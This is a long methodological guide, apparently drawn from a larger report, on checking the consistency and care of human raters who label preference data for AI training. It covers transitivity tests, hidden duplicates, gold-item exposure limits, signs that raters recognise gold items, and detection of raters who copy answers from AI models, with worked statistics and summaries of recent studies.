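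If each of the three judgements departs from a settled ranking with probability q, the rater gives circular answers with probability q(1 − q), which is half the mismatch rate for duplicates. A rater whose q is 20% is transitive on 84% of triples. A rater who guesses is transitive on 75%, because only two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. Amidei considers the test unsuitable for forced choices for this reason. Distinguishing a q of 10% from one of 20%, with a 5% risk of mistaking either for the other, takes about 100 duplicates or 235 triples.

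Some triples can't fail the test. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which applies it to AI judges, notes that if B beats both A and C, any answer about A and C is consistent. A rater choosing at random would fail half of the triples in which the first two answers form a chain, but only a quarter of all triples, so a team must state which triples its failure rate includes.

With a tie option, 13 of the 27 possible sets of answers are transitive, so random choices pass only 48% of the time. But honest answers can also fail when ties are allowed. A rater may see no difference between A and B or between B and C, yet notice the larger difference between A and C. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), pooled judgements were transitive on 96% of triples without ties and 75% with them. Corrected for chance, those rates are about 0.84 and 0.52, so the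 lower chance rate doesn't explain the whole drop. The failures came from triples like the example above.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists two other innocent causes of circles: near ties between answers that differ mainly in style, and subjective tasks with several defensible answers. Amidei warns that the test works poorly when the criterion is vague, because a person may judge one pair on grammar and the next on fluency. Preference raters usually judge overall quality, so this warning applies to most of their work.

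The test also requires three responses to the same prompt, and many projects collect only two. Adding a third response requires two more comparisons, though both produce new training data. If raters rank all three responses in a single step, the ranking can't be circular, so it can't be used for this test.

### Predicting a rater with a language model

Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025), in *ARTICLE*, presented at the AAAI conference, estimate consistency from ordinary labels alone. Their premise is that an inconsistent annotator is hard to predict. The method has three steps:

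1. Pick ten of the annotator's labels at random and put them in a language model's prompt as examples.
2. Ask the model to predict the annotator's remaining labels.
3. Compute an F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed labels against false alarms, and remove the annotator if it falls below a threshold.

The researchers tested the method on two datasets of offensive comments. With a threshold of 0.45, it kept about 70% of annotators in one and 55% in the other. They then had the model predict how Democrats, Republicans and independents would label new comments. Its predictions were better than those made after filtering with CrowdTruth, which scores annotators by their agreement with others. For Democrats, F1 rose from 0.669 to 0.696 on one dataset and from 0.449 to 0.616 on the other.

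This evidence is weaker than it looks because the same language model chose whom to remove and then measured the improvement, so the remaining labels were bound to fit the model better. In one dataset, the same five people labelled each set of 20 comments, so many annotators probably had only about ten labels left for the test. However, the results do not depend entirely on one model. When the researchers used different language models to flag the lower-scoring half of annotators, any two models' lists overlapped by roughly three-quarters to four-fifths, compared with half by chance.

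Predictability is also different from consistency. Someone with firm but unusual views may be hard for a model to predict, and the researchers acknowledge that the method can't reliably separate justified disagreement from inconsistency. It is therefore more likely than a duplicate to flag a rater for unusual taste. But a careless rater who always picks the longer response would be very easy to predict.

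The researchers did not test the method on preference pairs, where ten examples could put 20 long responses in the prompt. A team could try it on existing data to decide which raters should get extra duplicates, but a low score alone is not enough reason to remove a rater.

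## What studies of repeated judgements have found

A repeat agreement of 68% could be alarming or ordinary, depending on how often attentive people repeat their own judgements, which few researchers have measured. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the main computational linguistics archive, which lists more than 80,000 papers, and found only 56 that reported agreement between a rater's first and second answers.

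More than half of the 56 papers concerned machine translation. Fifteen didn't give enough detail to work out the gap between showings, and most of the others repeated items in the same session, when raters could still have remembered their answers. Authors who gave a reason for the repeats usually mentioned quality control or consistency. None considered that a changed answer might be valid, or might reveal something about the item.

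### Choosing between the same two responses again

The closest published match to a hidden duplicate comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. People recruited online compared pairs of AI responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one response in each pair drew on stored facts about the person. Three days later, ten of these people judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. Agreement was 68%, as discussed earlier, with 73.9% where the first preference was strong and 58.6% where it was slight.

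With 75 pairs, the 95% interval for the overall rate runs from about 57% to 77%. This interval is too narrow, because each person supplied seven or eight of the pairs and some people are more consistent than others. If results from the same person are weakly correlated (0.1), the 75 pairs contain about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the interval widens to 53–80%. The difference in stability between strong and slight preferences is also uncertain. If both were equally stable, a difference at least that large would still appear about one time in six.

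Some of the 24 mismatches may not be reversals. Raters could answer "about the same", as they did in 18% of the study's main judgements, and switching to that answer after preferring one option counted as a mismatch. The earlier conversion of 68% into a 20% error rate treats every mismatch as a reversal, so 20% may be too high.

The pairs were also unusual because, for each person, a language model screened 100 candidate pairs and kept the 15 with the largest differences due to memory. Large differences should make choosing easier, but these choices often depended on how much personal detail someone wanted in an answer, which may vary from day to day.

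The decision to drop slight preferences left the researchers with 291 of 821 usable judgements for their reward model. Their evidence for dropping them was 29 repeated pairs, and people also failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences.

### The same labels two weeks later

Abercrombie and colleagues ran their own experiment with a longer gap. They asked crowd workers to label 50 short texts for each of four tasks and to label the same texts again two weeks later. Sixteen of the 30 people who started completed everything.

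| Task | Possible labels | Same person, both times | Two different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a text is offensive | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Whether a text is positive, negative or objective | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | | 74.2% | 66.7% |

The researchers deliberately picked texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so these rates are probably lower than a random sample would give. Raw agreement also depends on the number of labels. If people used every label equally often, chance agreement would be 50% with two labels and 33% with three. Corrected for chance on that assumption, agreement is about 0.59 on the third task and about 0.49 on the first, although the first has the higher raw rate.

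People agreed with themselves more than with one another, which the argument for duplicates depends on, but by only 7.5 points overall. For the offensiveness task, the formula from the previous section implies that a team would need about half as many duplicates as checks against another rater, assuming that everyone was careful.

The 16 people had similar scores, from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Each had 200 repeated items, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points. Subtracting the chance variance leaves real differences with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so even 200 duplicates per person would rank them unreliably.

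Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that raters' agreement with one another and with their own earlier answers would together show why labels vary. If raters disagree with one another but repeat their own answers, the item may be subjective. If they also change their own answers, the item may be ambiguous or difficult, or the work may be poor. To test this, two specialists marked each text as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 on the four tasks, and their final verdicts had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement. The experiment was small, but its results don't support diagnosing the cause of a mismatch from agreement rates alone.

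### Small moves on a rating scale

On a graded scale, a changed answer may reflect only a small change in judgement. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, eight people rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses from 1 to 5. Each person saw three pairs twice, with at least 12 other items in between and the responses in reverse order the second time. In a second round, they rated similarity of meaning and similarity of form separately. The two ratings of a pair matched exactly in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. No rating moved by more than one point in either round.

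These raters were evidently paying attention. Each round also included two catch items per person, which showed the same response on both sides. Of the 48 ratings on these items, 46 were the expected 5, and the other two were 4s that one person gave to the same item. Attentive raters can therefore pass nearly every catch item and still slightly change a third of their overall ratings.

Different people's overall ratings of the same pair were within one point of each other only 78% of the time, so people agreed with their own earlier ratings much more than with each other's. But some people may have remembered their earlier ratings, because the whole study took each person about an hour and a gap of 12 items may have lasted less than ten minutes. Judging similarity also differs from judging preference, since reversing two responses should not change how similar they are, and a rater who has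 no idea which response is better can still see that they are alike.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports repeated ratings across a much longer gap. Representatives of three disability organisations rated how well AI-generated images portrayed their communities, from 1 to 5. One of them rated some of the images again six months later. The quadratic weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54, which is not the share of ratings that stayed the same. This version of kappa penalises a change by the square of its size, so a four-point move counts 16 times as much as a one-point move.

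Most changes were to a neighbouring rating. The researchers interpret the changes as better judgement rather than noise, because in several examples the rater lowered a score after apparently noticing an error, such as an implausible use of a cane. This is plausible but relies on a few examples the researchers selected. The overall spread of ratings was similar in both rounds, so there is little sign that the rater became stricter in general. With only one rater, it is impossible to separate learning from ordinary wavering.

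The project first asked representatives to choose between two images. They struggled when the images failed in different ways, such as when one infantilised a disabled person and the other left out the disability altogether. Preference raters face similar choices when one response is inaccurate and the other ignores half of the question.

A person who repeats the same task can be much more consistent on one part of it than on another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into passages and gave each passage one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between these rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the passages began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The expert had designed the labels, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes.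 In two of the myths, the expert often used the same label one step earlier or later, which a line-by-line comparison counts as disagreement.

Shvets also had three language models repeat the task, and their labels were steadier, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85. Shvets proposes that unusually stable labels could be a sign that a model produced work attributed to a person. This is only a hypothesis from a study of one person, and the models repeated the task almost immediately. But a rater who secretly pasted every comparison into a chatbot might well have higher repeat agreement than an honest rater.

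### Similar items with different scores

Most preference datasets contain no planted duplicates, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for pairs of similar items rated by the same person. People score AI responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms, both on scales of about 100 points. The researchers used software to measure how close two prompts were in meaning, and called a pair inconsistent if the person's scores differed by 15 points or more. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

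The PRISM figure combines cases where raters changed their minds with cases where the responses differed. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the other pairs, the rater may have scored a better response higher. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. It rose to about 55% when they used a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs with the same similarity threshold.

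The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. The researchers judged that four of the pairs were not equivalent. In one of these, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Their average harm scores were 28 and 51. A rater who scored these prompts 23 points apart is counted as inconsistent in the 35.7% figure, even though the researchers expected the second prompt to get a higher score.

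The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test. A person's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. Most people (89%) gave similar scores to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but only 58% did so for two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person scored one reactor request 100 and the other 0. The average scores for the two reactor requests were 15 points apart, so the raters as a group may have seen a difference that the researchers did not.

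### Four reasons for a changed answer

To try to explain the changes, Ghafouri and colleagues then took the 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt, the response and the model that wrote it were identical, and sorted them into four categories.

| Cause | What it means | Example and scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real opinion but has to answer | A routine reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
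| Constructed preference | The rater forms an opinion on the spot, based on whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads or misunderstands the task, or the rating tool fails | A response that only repeats the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater has a real opinion that is still forming | A response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

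The remedy depends on the cause. The researchers suggest excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, improving the question where people construct preferences, and fixing the task or screening raters where there are artifacts. They would keep genuine preferences as training data. In the model from the previous section, the indecision parameter δ would include most of the first, second and fourth causes, while misreading would look more like carelessness.

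The categories are useful as a list of possibilities, but the counts are weak evidence of how common each cause is. The researchers selected only cases where the scores were at least 15 points apart, so the 44 cases can't show how often people gave the same score twice. The three scores for "Hello" make three pairs, so one person's scores for one greeting may account for three of the 25 non-attitudes.

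The researchers also sorted cases by whether they thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They regard the strong link between content and category as support for their scheme, but they chose the category partly by content. Someone who moved the slider carelessly could also have given "Hello" scores of 10 and 100.

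A rater's scores can change without changing which answer the rater prefers. If a rater gives the Kanye West answer 87 one day and 54 another, but would give a rival answer 30 on both days, they prefer the first answer both times. If they would give the rival 60 on both days, their preference reverses. A rater could also raise every score by 20 points and never change a choice. The PRISM cases therefore show that some people use a rating scale very unevenly, but not how often they would reverse a comparison.

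### Inconsistency and stricter harm ratings

The paper's most consequential result uses another measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how widely each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected in a random set of the same person's scores. The measure does not involve repeated items.

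People in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. In simulated panels of five raters, removing the less consistent people reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who trained an assistant on the filtered labels would probably teach it to treat more requests as harmful.

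The researchers conclude that inconsistency is not just noise that averages out. However, their measure may penalise raters for distinguishing between prompts. For example, if one prompt asks about self-harm in order to prevent it and another asks for a method, a rater who scores them 15 and 90 varies more and has a lower average than one who scores them 90 and 95. The first rater would tend to look both inconsistent and permissive, though they may have read the prompts more closely. Dividing by each rater's usual variation adjusts for how they use the scale but doesn't solve this problem.

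Inconsistency also varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad raters. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained very little of it, so a team could not have screened out the more inconsistent raters at recruitment. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model, so the 18.6% is a reason for caution when deciding whom to remove but does not show that the filtered labels are more accurate.

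### How well people remember their choices

Duplicates are informative only if raters judge the pair afresh rather than repeat a choice they remember. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that people may remember their choices poorly. In its experiment, fifty crowd workers each made 20 choices between two short AI responses. After half of the choices, workers saw a single response, labelled as the one they had selected, and were asked to explain why it was better. Four times per worker, the response shown was actually the one they had rejected.

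Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps (95% interval 86% to 94%). Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it when people chose between photographs of faces. All 18 reports came from 11 people, and the other 39 missed all four of their swaps. Because the results cluster by person, the interval understates the true uncertainty.

Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. In 69 cases, the explanation matched the response the person had originally chosen, even though the page showed the other one. Others may have trusted the heading over their memory, or decided that a software error was not their responsibility. Participants' choices also matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many pairs may have been too close for the choice to be memorable.

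If people often fail to notice a swap within seconds, few are likely to remember most of their choices a week later, which is mildly reassuring for the use of hidden duplicates. But a duplicate shows both responses together, so the rater is more likely to recognise the pair, and the 69 explanations suggest that people keep some memory of the original.

The 91% does not measure how often people repeat a choice, because nobody judged the same pair twice. Someone who missed all four swaps might still make the same choice every time if asked again. It is also not an error rate for preference data, because ordinary rating software records the choice without swapping it. Wu lists the stability of repeated choices as future work.

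### Why no single rate is normal

| Study | People | Task and scale | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 10 | Choosing between AI responses, five options | 3 days | 68% chose the same side |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | 16 | Labelling text, two or three labels | 2 weeks | 74% gave the same label |
| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* | 8 | Rating similarity, 1–5 | At least 12 items | 67–79% gave the same rating, all within one point |
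| *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* | 1 | Rating images, 1–5 | 6 months | Weighted kappa 0.54 |
| Shvets | 1 | Dividing and labelling myths, seven labels | 5 weeks to 10 months | Kappa 0.47–0.73 for divisions, 0.17–0.29 for labels |
| Ghafouri and colleagues, PRISM | Many | Scoring responses, about 100 points | Not fixed | 19.9% of similar pairs at least 15 points apart |
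| Ghafouri and colleagues, PluriHarms | 100 | Scoring harm, about 100 points | Not fixed | 35.7% of similar pairs at least 15 points apart |

Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies that varied the gap between judgements while keeping the task the same, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. Both found that consistency declined as the gap grew. Differences in the task and the items can hide this effect when rates are compared across studies. For example, people repeated 74% of their labels after two weeks but only 68% of their preferences after three days.

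The scoring rule can affect measured consistency as much as the raters do. The similarity ratings were 67% consistent when only exact matches counted and 100% consistent when a one-point difference was allowed. The mix of items has a similar effect. If the rates for strong and slight preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* held elsewhere, a rater would repeat about 71% of their choices if 80% of their first preferences were strong, but about 62% if only 20% were.

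A team therefore can't take a pass mark from any of these studies. It can measure its own normal rate of self-agreement by giving duplicates to raters it has other reasons to believe are careful, with the same kinds of comparisons, answer options and time between repeats as everyone else. If the true rate is near 75%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 290 duplicates, or 29 from each of ten raters, and more if some of those raters are much more consistent than others.

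## When raters recognise planted items

Gold accuracy and repeat agreement measure a rater's ordinary work only if the rater treats planted items like any others. Liu, Cai and colleagues explicitly assume in their theory that a rater puts the same effort into golden questions as into the rest of the queue. Raters who can tell which items are gold can save their effort for those, and the score then measures only how they behave when they know someone is checking.

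The coin-flipping model gives the size of the error. Suppose a rater judges only half of their ordinary work with care, so η is 0.5, and the gold items are so clear that careful raters always match them. The rater recognises a share r of the gold items and judges all of those carefully. The team's estimate of η is then

r + (1 − r)η

| Share of gold recognised | Gold accuracy | Estimated η (true value 0.5) |
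|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 0.5 |
| 25% | 81% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 |

Extra gold items only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. The same error makes the team misread duplicates. If this rater's careful answers are fairly steady, with an indecision δ of 0.2, the rater will repeat 70% of their choices. A team that believes η is 1 will calculate a δ of 0.6 and conclude that the rater is conscientious but often torn.

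Raters who recognise gold items can also hide sabotage. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a contractor for various AI companies who either chooses at random or deliberately picks the worst response. A rater who did each half the time would match about 25% of clear gold items, so ten hidden items would usually be enough to detect them. If they recognised the gold items, they could answer only those properly and score 100%.

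### What gives an item away

The most basic giveaway is text that looks different from the ordinary responses. Gold responses that project staff wrote may contain typing errors that an AI model would rarely make. Gold responses from an older model stand out once a newer model writes the ordinary ones, which was a weakness of Scale's benchmark items in 2019. Formatting can also give gold responses away, for example if they are plain paragraphs while ordinary responses have headings and bullet points.

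Taking gold from the current queue avoids most of these problems. For gold from elsewhere, a team can show 40 pairs to someone who knows the project and ask them to pick out the gold, with a coin toss deciding beforehand whether each pair is gold or ordinary. Someone guessing would classify 26 or more correctly only about 4% of the time, so a score that high suggests that raters could spot the gold too.

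Obvious answers are harder to avoid, because gold items need clear answers. Whether raters can use them to spot gold depends on how many ordinary pairs are just as clear. Suppose a queue of 400 comparisons contains 20 gold items, all very clear. If 20% of the ordinary pairs are just as clear, a very clear pair has a 21% chance of being gold. If only 2% are, the chance is 72%. Clear ordinary pairs are likely to be rarer when both responses come from the same strong model. A team can therefore leave these pairs in the queue, even though they add little to the training data, and avoid gold items that are far clearer than any ordinary pair.

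Raters can also recognise gold items because they are reused. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, note that questions from a small pool repeat and workers flag them. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, showed that workers who share what they see can identify reused gold.

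Raters also have innocent reasons to discuss items with each other. According to Cox, contractors on OpenAI projects use Slack channels to ask one another for advice, and often post an example. Such channels can help raters apply the guidelines consistently, and a ban would probably move the conversation somewhere the team can't see it. The team can instead answer questions by explaining the relevant rule, without revealing whether the item is gold, and retire any gold item that someone posts.

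Giving raters feedback on a gold item also reveals it, but feedback can improve their work. Hettiachchi and colleagues tested five common ways to make crowd workers more accurate at drawing boxes around faces in photographs, including bonuses and splitting up the task. Only "visible gold", which gives workers feedback on their answers to test questions, improved the work. A preference team can use its retired gold items for this kind of training and keep the current ones hidden.

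### Natural-looking gold and instructed checks

Instructed checks are the easiest planted items to recognise because the prompt identifies them as checks. In the Prolific experiment described earlier, Liu, Cai and colleagues used the same two pairs as checks for both groups. For one group, they added a sentence to the prompt identifying it as an attention check and giving the response to select. Accuracy on the other pairs differed by 11 percentage points between people who passed the natural-looking checks and those who failed them, and by 7 points for the instructed checks.

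The result only slightly favours natural-looking gold. Each person judged seven ordinary pairs, so the gaps are 0.8 and 0.5 of one pair. With only two gold items, one mistake was also enough to put someone in the group that failed.

The two kinds of check differ in more than how easy they are to recognise. The researchers chose at random which response the instruction would name, so it sometimes named the worse one. In one example, a user asks how to make an ex feel bad on social media, and the rater has to choose the safer response. The first response advises against it and the second explains how to do it, but the added sentence tells the rater to select the second. A rater who compared the responses carefully but missed that sentence would therefore fail the check. This could account for part of the smaller gap, because some of the people who failed may have been good raters.

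Everyone in the experiment also knew there was a check, because the task description offered a bonus, worth half the base payment, for getting right an attention check that "looks similar to the others". People who couldn't identify it had a reason to take care over every pair, so the experiment doesn't show how raters behave when they aren't expecting a test. Nine pairs were also too few for anyone to learn what gold items tend to look like, as a rater might over several months.

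The ordinary pairs were fairly clear, so the result may not hold for close comparisons. The gold pairs were even clearer: a reward model gave the labelled answer a probability above 0.9999. Some errors on the ordinary pairs may still have been honest. In one such pair, a user wants to shame a political opponent in a debate, and both responses suggest ways to do it.

### Exposure limits and replacement

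The exposure count of a gold item is the number of times it has appeared, over all raters. A limit on this count determines how many new items a team needs:

new items per week = raters × gold items per rater per week / exposure limit

If 300 raters see 20 gold items a week each, that makes 6,000 showings. With a limit of 50 showings per item, the team needs 120 new items every week.

| Exposure limit | New items per week | Share of raters who see each item |
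|---|---|---|
| 25 | 240 | 8% |
| 50 | 120 | 17% |
| 100 | 60 | 33% |
| 300 | 20 | 100% |

The last column assumes that no rater sees an item twice. A limit of 50 is a starting point, and a team whose raters talk often may need a lower one. A limit can't protect an item that leaks on its first showing, so items should also have an expiry date.

Liu, Cai and colleagues warn that having too few golden questions leaves the system open to attack. They recommend up to 100, which may be enough for a short project. But if 300 raters shared the same 100 items for 50 weeks, each rater would see every item about ten times.

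Replacing gold items can take more time than the monitoring. If 20 people vote on each candidate and one candidate in three is clear enough to keep, each new gold item takes 60 judgements. At 120 items a week and five minutes per judgement, that is 600 hours a week, while raters spend only 500 hours a week answering gold items. If a reward model screens the candidates first, three people check each one and half of them pass, the time falls to 60 hours, but the evidence that each answer is right is weaker.

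Software can also create gold items. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite work by Oleson and co-authors in which this supplied more gold without raising costs. For preference pairs, the software would usually damage a good response. It should vary the damage, because if one response in every gold pair is missing its last paragraph, raters who notice the pattern will recognise gold pairs they have never seen.

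Another option is to show fewer gold items. If the 200 most reliable raters see 10 a week instead of 20, the number of showings drops to 4,000 and the number of new items to 80.

A low limit makes items harder to audit. After 50 showings, the measured pass rate of an item with a true rate of 85% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the team will sometimes retire a faulty item before collecting enough results to identify the fault.

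### Signs of recognition

Raters who recognise gold should do better on old items, which they have had more chances to see or hear about. Suppose a rater matches 90% of 200 old items and 78% of 200 new ones. The gap is 12 points, and its standard error is

√(0.90 × 0.10/200 + 0.78 × 0.22/200) = 3.6 points

The 95% interval for the gap is about 5 to 19 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, one rater who sees 20 gold items a week needs 20 weeks to produce 400 results, while a group of 20 raters produces as many in one week. A team can therefore detect a leak within a group much sooner than it can detect that one rater is recognising items.

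Old gold may also be easier simply because audits have already removed the faulty items. Comparing earlier and later results on the same items avoids this problem. With 120 items shown 50 times each, the team can compare the first 25 showings of every item with the last 25, which gives 3,000 results on each side. If accuracy rises from 85% to 88%, the 3-point gap has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Raters may simply have improved, but then their accuracy on brand-new gold should have risen too.

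The time raters spend on gold items can also suggest that they recognise them. Checco and colleagues found that workers spent longer on questions they knew were probably gold. The workers did not neglect the other questions, and the overall quality of their work rose, so recognising gold does not always mean that a rater is skimping on the rest. A rater who remembers the answer may instead be unusually quick. The team should compare times on gold items with times on ordinary pairs of similar length and clarity, because easy pairs take less time. It should also use medians, so that one long break doesn't distort the result.

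The most direct evidence comes from blind audits, in which an expert judges some of the rater's ordinary pairs without seeing the rater's choices. Low agreement on close pairs is weak evidence of carelessness, so the audit should use pairs on which people split about 95 to 5. Suppose a rater has a gold accuracy of 95%, which implies an η of 0.9. By the earlier formula, this rater should agree with the expert on about 86% of the audited pairs. If they agree on only 65 out of 100, the implied η is about 0.37, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.14 to 0.60. The rater is evidently taking much less care over ordinary pairs than over gold items.

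Raters can recognise duplicates too, and repeating an earlier answer from memory can make even random choices look consistent. A rater who guesses on every new pair but remembers half of their answers will agree with themselves on 75% of repeats. If a rater takes four minutes over a pair the first time and 20 seconds the second time, they may well have remembered it.

### Raters who use an AI model

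A rater who pastes every comparison into an AI model can pass the gold and duplicate checks without recognising any planted items. Gold items have clear answers, so a good model will usually get them right, especially if the team selected the items with a reward model. The model will also tend to make the same choice on a duplicate. If it matches 95% of the gold items and repeats 90% of its choices, the formulas give an η of 0.9 and a δ of about 0.11, values that would suit a careful and unusually decisive person. Passing these checks therefore no longer proves that a person made the judgements.

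The loss is greatest on close comparisons, where the developer wants to learn people's tastes but gets the model's. A rater who only consults a model may have a similar effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), researchers gave some of their 410 annotators AI suggestions for subjective labels. These annotators often adopted the suggestions, which made the distribution of labels more like the model's. They were no faster, but felt more confident. AI models graded against the resulting labels had F1 scores up to 0.56 higher on some labels than when graded against labels from people working alone. A developer that tests its assistant this way could mistake the higher scores for progress.

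It is unclear how many raters do this. Most of the evidence concerns people who write answers to open questions, and the estimates vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys with 250 participants and found AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some may have been copying the question into a chatbot, and others pasting in an answer they had written themselves elsewhere.

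*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers instead of workers. Of the 100 who had collected free text through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed AI use. That figure counts every researcher who had noticed any AI use, so it is not the share of workers who use AI. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

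The largest study is more reassuring. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers and matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to 712,930 submissions. AI-assisted submissions were rare, concentrated among a few workers, and routinely approved. The study may undercount them, because people donated their histories and heavy cheats may have been less willing to do so. ChatGPT histories also don't show the use of other companies' models.

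Even rare AI use could matter in preference data if a prolific rater is responsible. In Anthropic's 2022 project, about 20 workers produced some 80% of the data, so one of them could have filled around 4% of the dataset with AI-generated judgments.

The most direct evidence about people who train AI comes from Cox, who spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one of them described the practice as common among thousands of contractors. Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, said it bans AI use and immediately removes anyone it catches. These accounts show that the problem exists but do not include a rate. The work also included written critiques as well as ratings.

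An internal document tells the contractors' reviewers not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. The reviewers instead look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Only speed applies to a rater who just clicks on a response, and very fast clicking can equally indicate guessing. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which also reveals little when the answer is a click.

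### Looking for judgement beyond the model's

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for ratings that consist only of a choice. It measures whether a rater's answers contain any information that an AI model's answers do not.

1. Ask an AI model to judge the same pairs, and group the pairs by its answer.
2. Within each group, calculate how often the rater agrees with other raters about the same pair.
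3. Subtract how often the rater's answer on one pair matches another rater's answer on a different pair from the group.

For example, take the pairs where the model picks response A. Suppose 95% of people prefer A on half of these pairs, and 45% do on the other half. Two careful raters will agree about the same pair 70.5% of the time. Their answers to different pairs will match 58% of the time, because both often pick A. The difference is 12.5 points. A rater who copies the model picks A every time and matches a careful rater 70% of the time, whether the pairs are the same or different, so the difference is zero. The difference is also about zero for a rater who guesses.

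The method needs several people's judgements on each pair, which many projects don't collect. It also depends on the team's AI model giving answers similar to those of the model the rater uses. The researchers tested the method by adding simulated cheats to two datasets of subjective labels, and it was the most robust of those they compared. They expect it to work on raters who sometimes copy a model or guess. Catching a rater who thinks about each pair and then blends in the model's answer may take many items with verified answers. An honest rater with unusual tastes can also get a low score, because they may agree with other people no more often than chance would predict.

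A team could also plant gold items that AI models tend to get wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten responses might be a source of such items, since models often disagreed with the human majority on them. If careful people match 90% of the gold answers and a popular AI model matches 30%, a ten-item test with a pass mark of 7 would fail about 1% of careful people and pass about 1% of those who copy the model. The team would need a large majority of human votes behind each answer, from people it had watched at work or had other reasons to trust. It would also have to keep testing the items on new models, because an item no longer detects copying once the model that raters use gets it right.

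## Acting on the scores

A careless rater and a careful one who has misread a rule can have the same gold accuracy. The team may have to remove the careless rater, but the other may need only ten minutes with the guidelines. Agreement on hidden duplicates helps the team tell them apart.

### Reading the two scores together

| | High repeat agreement | Low repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|
| High gold accuracy | Probably sound work. Next check: a small blind audit of ordinary pairs, in case the rater recognises gold or copies an AI model. | Many close comparisons, or recognised gold. Next check: see whether the changed answers fall on pairs that divide other raters, and try brand-new gold. |
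| Low gold accuracy | A misread guideline, a different standard or faulty gold. Next check: sort the misses by rule, and see whether good raters miss the same items. | Carelessness, or a task the rater can't do. Next check: look at speed and left-right clicking, then at the rater's training and subject knowledge. |

"High" and "low" here mean relative to careful raters on the same project who judge a similar mix of pairs. If the confidence interval for a score crosses the dividing line, the team doesn't yet know which cell the rater belongs in and should collect more results.

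Under the coin-flipping model, repeat agreement can exceed accuracy on very clear gold items only by luck, so a rater whose repeat agreement is well above their gold accuracy is probably not guessing. They may be remembering their answers or consistently applying a rule such as "the longer response is better".

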